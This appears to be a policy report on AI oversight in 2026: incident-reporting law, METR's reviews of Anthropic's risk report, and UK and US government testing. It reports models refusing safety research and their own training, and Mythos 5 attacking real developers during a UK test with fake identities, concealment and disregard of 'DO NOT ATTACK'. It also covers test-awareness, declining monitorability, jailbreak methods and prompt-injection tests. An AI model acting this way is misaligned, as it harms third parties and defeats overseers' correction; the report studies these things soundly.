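A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that California's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If companies had to report every break-in and every case of a model cheating on a test, the office could miss the few that mattered. AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins like any other business, and models often cheat in ways that endanger nobody. OpenAI wrote that most such cheating consists of simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website.

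The law's preamble, however, describes timely reports as essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", even though three of the four categories apply only after somebody has suffered harm. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a significant cyberattack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

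Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. They would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if it had harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena also object that the present definition is circular. A company may need a full investigation to decide whether an agent's conduct was deceptive or showed a greater catastrophic risk, but reports are meant to give the authorities the information they need to make that kind of judgement.

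If California had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access by an internal model, with the same 15-day deadline, the state would have heard about the late-May sightings by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that the team that saw the activity would have recognised it as reportable and told the right people. Even the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not see the significance of the message board. The emergency office would also have needed staff who could recognise the danger and some means of making OpenAI act on it.

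A shorter deadline would not solve this problem. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The 72 hours therefore begin before the company is certain, but Illinois defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so it would still be unclear whether the breach had to be reported.

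Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to keep a wider reporting duty manageable. A developer could send a brief notice first and a full account once it had contained the incident. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymise some of them. Regulators would have the power to adjust the categories as they learned which events mattered, and to investigate when a short report was not enough. Arnold and Llerena also warn against tying the duty to a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

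OpenAI lobbied against California's law in 2025 but now wants it strengthened. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect established developers from smaller competitors, though he accepted the safeguards might also be necessary. What smaller companies would pay depends on whether the rules extend to them. At the hearing, Guru asked whether to lower the law's computing threshold, because less capable models were now doing dangerous things too.

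Monitoring can reveal incidents that reporting rules miss because the company does not know about them. Anthropic did not know about its first three incidents until it went back through its logs, so even a very broad duty to report would have produced no reports at the time.

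## Anthropic's risk report: what an outside reviewer could check

On 14 August 2026, two weeks after disclosing its models' first known break-ins, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed one section of it in October. In the OpenAI case, outside investigators had reconstructed an attack from records of what the agents did. The reviewers of Anthropic's report had a harder task, because they were assessing the risk of something that had not happened and had no such records of it to examine.

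The section concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating applied to the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

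### Anthropic's argument

The case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims, which fall into four groups:

- Ability (Claim 1): The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Inclination (Claims 2–4): The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely to be present across most situations. Hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations should also do little harm.
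- Safeguards (Claims 5–6): Monitoring and other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of these problems.
- Coverage (Claims 7–8): Anthropic has considered the dangers that matter, and there is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The safeguards include automated review of the models' activity after the fact, checks on code changes, isolated test environments and filters that block some actions. Anthropic was least confident in them for the worst case, in which a model is misaligned in most situations and the company does not know. In that case, Anthropic thought the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on no such model existing, or on any such model lacking the skill to do much damage.

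Anthropic gave four kinds of evidence that no such model exists. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggested that hidden, pervasive misalignment was "unlikely". Its experiments with training designed to go wrong and its review of how it had trained the current models each suggested that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concluded from all four that it was "very unlikely", a stronger judgement than any of them supports alone.

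That reasoning can be sound if the four kinds of evidence would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer starts at even odds and each kind of evidence divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 1%. But if a deceptive model would have produced all four results anyway, they may count for little more than one of them, and the probability falls only to about 25%. The evidence is probably not fully independent, because experience with earlier models and tests of current ones both depend on how models behave when somebody is watching.

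Anthropic acknowledged several of these weaknesses. It wrote that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or have stronger covert capabilities. It also wrote that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grew, and that some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment, though a model's opinion on whether it is dangerous is not independent evidence.

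### What METR saw and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to take its description of tests, logs and safeguards largely on trust. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

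METR had received more information for some earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and METR could draw on its own tests of the model.

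In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk. METR viewed the supporting argument much less favourably, and its view varied from one statement to the next.

On hidden misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This judgement about the evidence does not mean they found a misaligned model. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in March, when it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's tests for misalignment were. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

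On safeguards, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be a good reason to withhold such examples, since a list of gaps in monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But a government official who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards, and could not have discovered the mistake by reading more carefully.

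Checking the claim about covert capabilities required tests outside the review's scope. METR did have some evidence from June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, these tests measured skill at software and research, and a model could be mediocre at research but good at avoiding detection.

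A statement elsewhere in the report shows how much difference access to the private version can make. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it concealed how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

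### Why the agreement rested on limited abilities

A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it has harmful aims, has the skill to act on them and gets past the safeguards. METR doubted the evidence about the models' aims and thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked, so the main reason to believe the risk was low was the models' limited skill. Whatever its aims, a model that often loses track of long tasks will probably struggle to carry out a complicated plan while people are trying to stop it.

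Outsiders can also judge a model's skill more easily than its aims. Customers and researchers use released models every day and notice where they fail. A model could in principle hide what it can do, but it would have to do so consistently, throughout training that rewards success and with a great many users. Harmful aims might appear only on the rare occasion when acting on them would succeed.

METR (2026) had taken a similar approach in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because its own tests supported the rating, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any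 key field of research.

METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk as low in both reviews but did not think Anthropic had shown that the rating was right. A regulator reading either review would need to record these findings separately. If it recorded only the agreement, Anthropic would have little reason to produce better evidence next time.

Confidence based on limited ability also weakens as models improve. The June tests of Mythos 5 did not establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find one. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) noted that current agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take humans weeks. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access. METR again agreed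 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The October agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk from any model that Anthropic has trained since.

### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Much of the difficulty would remain even if METR had run every test itself. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it never misbehaves. By a standard statistical rule, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about three divided by the number of tasks, or 0.03%. At that rate, a model that performs 100 million tasks for customers would misbehave 30,000 times, so the tests give little assurance against a failure that would be catastrophic even once.

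The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that behaves well because its situation looks like a test could pass any number of tests. A model can also behave badly because it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude broke into real organisations' systems after its testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model's behaviour depends partly on whether it treats its situation as real or simulated, and testers cannot fully control that.

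Behavioural tests alone therefore cannot establish some safety claims. Testers cannot show that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that is waiting for an opportunity may give the same answers as one with good aims. They cannot safely give a model a real chance to escape human control, and the model may recognise a simulated one. They also cannot show that the model's behaviour will stay the same after the next round of training.

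In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised one of its February ratings as a result. Testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed the gap, because the filters were working there.

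Other kinds of evidence could narrow these gaps. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of deception, or train a model to be misaligned on purpose to see whether the company's tests expose it. They can also plant harmful actions in the logs and count how many the monitoring system catches. A reviewer who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent also needs training records that show how much of that reasoning was graded, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what the grader likes. According to thezvi, the episodes Anthropic disclosed in August included considerable exposure of its models' written reasoning to grading during training.

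A defender of behavioural testing could reply that governments already rely on it for almost everything. Regulators approve medicines because patients in trials get better, often before anyone fully understands why, and examiners license pilots after watching them fly. Methods for reading a model's internal activity are immature, and researchers have to check them against behaviour anyway, so a regulator that waited for proof of good intentions would never approve a model.

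This reply works well for questions about what a model can do, or whether it often misbehaves in ordinary use. It is weaker for hidden misalignment because, unlike a medicine, a misaligned model could deliberately behave well during a test. A pilot who wanted to crash could also pass the flying test, so airlines use other protections, including a second pilot and medical checks. Anthropic needs its monitoring to work more like these protections. Behavioural tests can support a temporary judgement that the risk is low, provided that the safeguards have also withstood serious attempts to defeat them, but they cannot support a claim that the model is aligned.

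Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to the idea of verifying such reports at this stage. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Good scores may only mean that training has taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

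A regulator could help by insisting on more precise claims. A claim that monitoring catches at least 95% of planted break-in attempts within an hour is easier to check than "Harm is likely to be mitigated", although someone would still have to show that the planted attempts resembled what a capable model would try.

### How much assurance METR's reviews gave

METR's reviews can be compared using the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. The placements here are approximate because METR did not design its work to fit the scale.

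| METR's review | Main evidence from Anthropic | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Limited |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Withheld passages, draft internal review, written answers | Limited |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal report only | Below limited |
| Automated research section, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other non-public data | Between limited and moderate |

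The October review falls short of limited assurance because METR read a confidential document but did not test the models for the review. The reviewers could spot weak reasoning and any differences between the public and internal versions of the report, but they had little chance of noticing a test that Anthropic had left out of both.

To reach moderate assurance, the reviewers would have had to repeat some of Anthropic's tests, read its decision records and question the staff involved. The two highest assurance levels require years of continuous access, which METR did not have for any of the four reviews.

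Greater access makes it more likely that a company's account is honest and complete, but it does not guarantee that anyone can interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. An auditor with complete access might confirm that Anthropic had reported every test for misalignment truthfully and still not know whether the tests worked.

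Preparing for an outside check can itself be useful, however. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in by its models that its first search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

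### What a government reviewer could demand

METR's access has since grown. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

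Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR published an unflattering review in October despite these ties, but they would probably disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

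A government reviewer with suitable legal powers could require Anthropic to hand over the logs behind the monitoring examples, pick its own sample from the remaining logs, and test Model 2 before the company used it widely. It could question employees without their managers present and penalise false or incomplete answers, as American authorities did with Cruise. It could also ask every frontier developer the same questions, which would show whether Anthropic's monitoring was unusually weak or just better documented.

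Confidential evidence would also be less of an obstacle for a regulator. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could tell the public that redactions had affected its findings, but could not show why. A regulator bound by secrecy rules could read the same evidence and act on it without publishing it. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, so Cotra's case for publishing as much as possible would still apply.

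METR could recommend that Anthropic improve its monitoring, but it could not require the improvements or keep a model out of use until someone had tested them. A government body can do either only if a law gives it the power. It would also need staff who can recognise a weak argument in a 186-page report.

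## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its specialist staff can examine frontier models closely, but AISI has no power over developers and tests their models by agreement. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing targeted real people, and AISI had to write an incident report about its own testing.

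### Resources, access and methods

According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT's research plans give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. In October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government announced another £120 million, which equals two years of the planned budget.

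AISI's work covers hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). For some tests, AISI needs a model without its protections. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can, as a "trusted testing partner", disable the filters that block cyberattacks to measure the most a model can do. For a later investigation, it also had access to the models' full written reasoning.

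No law guarantees AISI a minimum testing period before a model's release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that quick releases and computing costs were putting pressure on outside testers in general, who sometimes get only days with a new model.

AISI shares findings with developers and publishes some of them. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, presented two years of results as trends across the industry. These trends can help a minister see how fast models' hacking skills are improving, but they are little use for checking one company's safety report. AISI has also published accounts of some individual models.

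AISI's work on safeguards comes closest to a full process of correction, in which its staff look for ways around a model's protections, tell the developer and can then test again. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of its products, retrained some filters and changed how it enforced some rules. According to the UK government, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so finding one may no longer take several hours.

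### Tests of two Claude models

In November 2025 AISI reported on three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that it had tested before release. It used simulated scenarios to test whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage. But the early Opus 4.5 and the already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, objecting to its direction or scope, or to taking part in their own training. The models were open about refusing, but their refusals would have been a practical problem for a company that depended on them for this research.

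The early version of Opus 4.5 remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but both could tell tests from real use when asked, so the absence of sabotage is only moderately reassuring. AISI tested Opus 4.5 before release, which gave Anthropic a chance to act on the results, but AISI could not require it to do so.

AISI's results can also qualify a company's own account. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. AISI found the model little different from other recent frontier models on individual hacking tasks, but it stood out in its ability to link many steps into a complete attack. Its performance kept improving as AISI let it process more tokens (small pieces of text), up to a limit of 100 million, so a tester using less computing power would have underestimated it.

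The simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model might not be able to attack well-defended systems. The evaluation did not contradict Anthropic, but it gave officials a better idea of which targets were at risk.

### The July 2026 incident

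That July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, one of them new. It ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times in total, with the developers' filters off. It also connected the agents to the open internet so they could download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They then found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, beginning on 25 July. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

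In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files containing harmful code and tried to plant hidden instructions for their AI coding assistants. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

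The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure had been narrow, and that people's vigilance had determined the outcome.

AISI attributed the incident partly to its own decisions:

- It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.
- It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the internet.
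- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

The last mistake does not fully explain the attacks, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

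AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had already notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted others affected. The disclosure was quick and unusually frank, but AISI was still investigating itself. It arranged an independent review by METR. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

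AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed evaluations. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most of its testing. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, during the pause. AISI could still have run other tests on Astra, but it had no power to make OpenAI wait for the ones it had paused.

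### Did Mythos 5 mistake real people for simulated ones?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. A natural explanation is that it had misunderstood the situation. AISI researchers tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October. During long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

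They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. When the model continued, a simulator imitated the internet's responses, so nobody outside the test was at risk.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Ignorance of the facts cannot explain the attacks, because the model answered correctly when asked about them.

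Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models, all Claude models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, models other than Mythos 5 also made unauthorised attacks.

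Mythos 5 often justified itself with poor reasoning. It often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the software project contained CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A human who used the assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

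These results show a weakness in any safety report that relies on asking a model what it would do. Mythos 5 could have passed an interview about the ethics of the attack and then carried it out. Monitoring a model's reasoning may not solve this either, because the monitor may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own earlier incident and write that the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that case.

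AISI and Anthropic shared findings throughout, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's study. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because of greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack in their first set of experiments but wrote more often that it might be in a test of its alignment.

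Better training should also make the models safer in ordinary use, while awareness of tests would not. The published results do not show how much each contributed. AISI also could not establish whether Mythos 5's training had caused the gap between its answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that doing so would require detailed information about the training process, which AISI cannot compel Anthropic to provide.

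### Models are becoming harder to oversee

On 2 December 2026 AISI published a broader warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Drawing on AISI's tests of frontier models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both.

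AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when told to. AISI found that other monitoring methods could not yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. In May, it had forecast that AI systems would become harder to oversee, based partly on interviews with 25 experts (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

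OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in GPT-6 Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. (Chain of thought means a model's written reasoning.) The paper proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of measurements so that independent evaluators can follow the trend. Järviniemi and colleagues had a related difficulty with Astra, which recognised simulations so often that they left it out of their first set of experiments.

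A clean result from a monitor is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in a new model than in an older one that wrote out more of its reasoning. Anyone relying on such a result needs to know how much misconduct the monitor catches in that model, because its predecessor's figure may be too high. Ordinary security controls also become more important. In another hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's own infrastructure, and a security alert exposed it, as in July. AISI treats its count of models cheating on tests as a minimum because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some cases.

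### The argument over voluntary access

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or its decision records, delay a release or fix a problem. If a developer ignores a finding, AISI can publish it or take it to ministers. AISI has a close link to ministers through Jade Leung, who in September 2026 became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

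The UK government defends the arrangement as a way to work "constructively" with companies to strengthen their safeguards. A developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model, and more candid about its faults, when the tester cannot fine it. Araujo and colleagues also thought that institutes without regulatory powers could move faster. The July incident offers some support for this view. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that it looked forward to partnering with AISI to learn more. The two then exchanged findings for months. A formal investigation might have made both sides more guarded.

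Critics answer that cooperation is least dependable when a company has the most to hide. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that public bodies needed legal powers to access models and block unsafe releases. Gyges's objection to METR's arrangement with Anthropic also applies to AISI, since a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily. Doing so would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws, but the company might prefer those risks to delaying an important product.

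The case for voluntary access is strongest for research and early testing, where both sides benefit from sharing problems. But voluntary access alone does not let the government stop a dangerous release if the company objects. Britain could keep AISI as a technical adviser and give a separate regulator the power to demand evidence and issue orders. Companies might then tell AISI less if they expected it to pass everything on to the regulator. The government would have to weigh that loss of information against the ability to act when persuasion failed.

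In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would put companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute independent of government. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The incidents of 2026 increased the pressure to regulate, but the October measures that Hürriyet Daily News described were investments: the extra money for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory working on biological threats. In December AISI was still part of DSIT and described itself as a research organisation.

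### Joint tests with other institutes

AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and AISI later reported that this work had begun. A wider network of institutes followed that November. American, British and Singaporean specialists led the network's first trial, which tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, so each institute could run it without asking Meta for special access.

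In a joint test, the institutes agree on the tasks and the model, run the tests separately and compare their results. Differences in the results can reveal problems with a test as well as with a model. The first trial showed that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents, and Britain led the work on hacking by agents in 2025. In May and June 2026, AISI announced separate agreements to work with Australia's institute and with Germany.

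Joint testing of an unreleased model is harder to arrange, because a developer that has agreed to let one institute test the model may not have agreed to share it with the others.

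## The US federal government: voluntary testing and a sudden order

The American counterpart to AISI also tests models by agreement, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. In June 2026 the department used that power to issue an order against Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their release. Anthropic took both offline worldwide, and officials never published the evidence for the order.

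### A testing centre without powers of its own

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It first signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Commerce said it had renegotiated the two older ones to match the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards, and research.

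By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and developers sometimes give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. Its tests with Anthropic showed that users could get past a model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed something or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

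CAISI's best-known published evaluation, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. In one experiment, agents working on ordinary tasks came across planted instructions to do something harmful, such as sending out a user's login details. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In another experiment, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

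The first result matters to any business that might build an agent on DeepSeek's model. The second is less informative about determined attackers, who can download the model's weights and train the refusals away. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to run these tests because the weights were public. To test an unreleased American model, it depends on the developer for access.

CAISI has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way (*Check Before Launch*, 2026). That is less than a quarter of what Britain planned to spend on AISI in 2025–26. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, which leaves it vulnerable if the White House changes its mind. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days because officials objected to his ties to the company. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports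 on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### The voluntary programme of August 2026

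President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency with expertise in hacking, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design a voluntary programme, and had to consult officials including NIST's director.

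Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

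Thirty days is a reasonable length for a test, about the same as the 20 business days in the European code of practice. But the US order sets this as a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply.

A White House official said on 3 August that the details of the voluntary tests were final, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their agents' break-ins. The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

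Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to journalists. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The text does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a detailed log of everyone who used it, and officials from several agencies would share the work.

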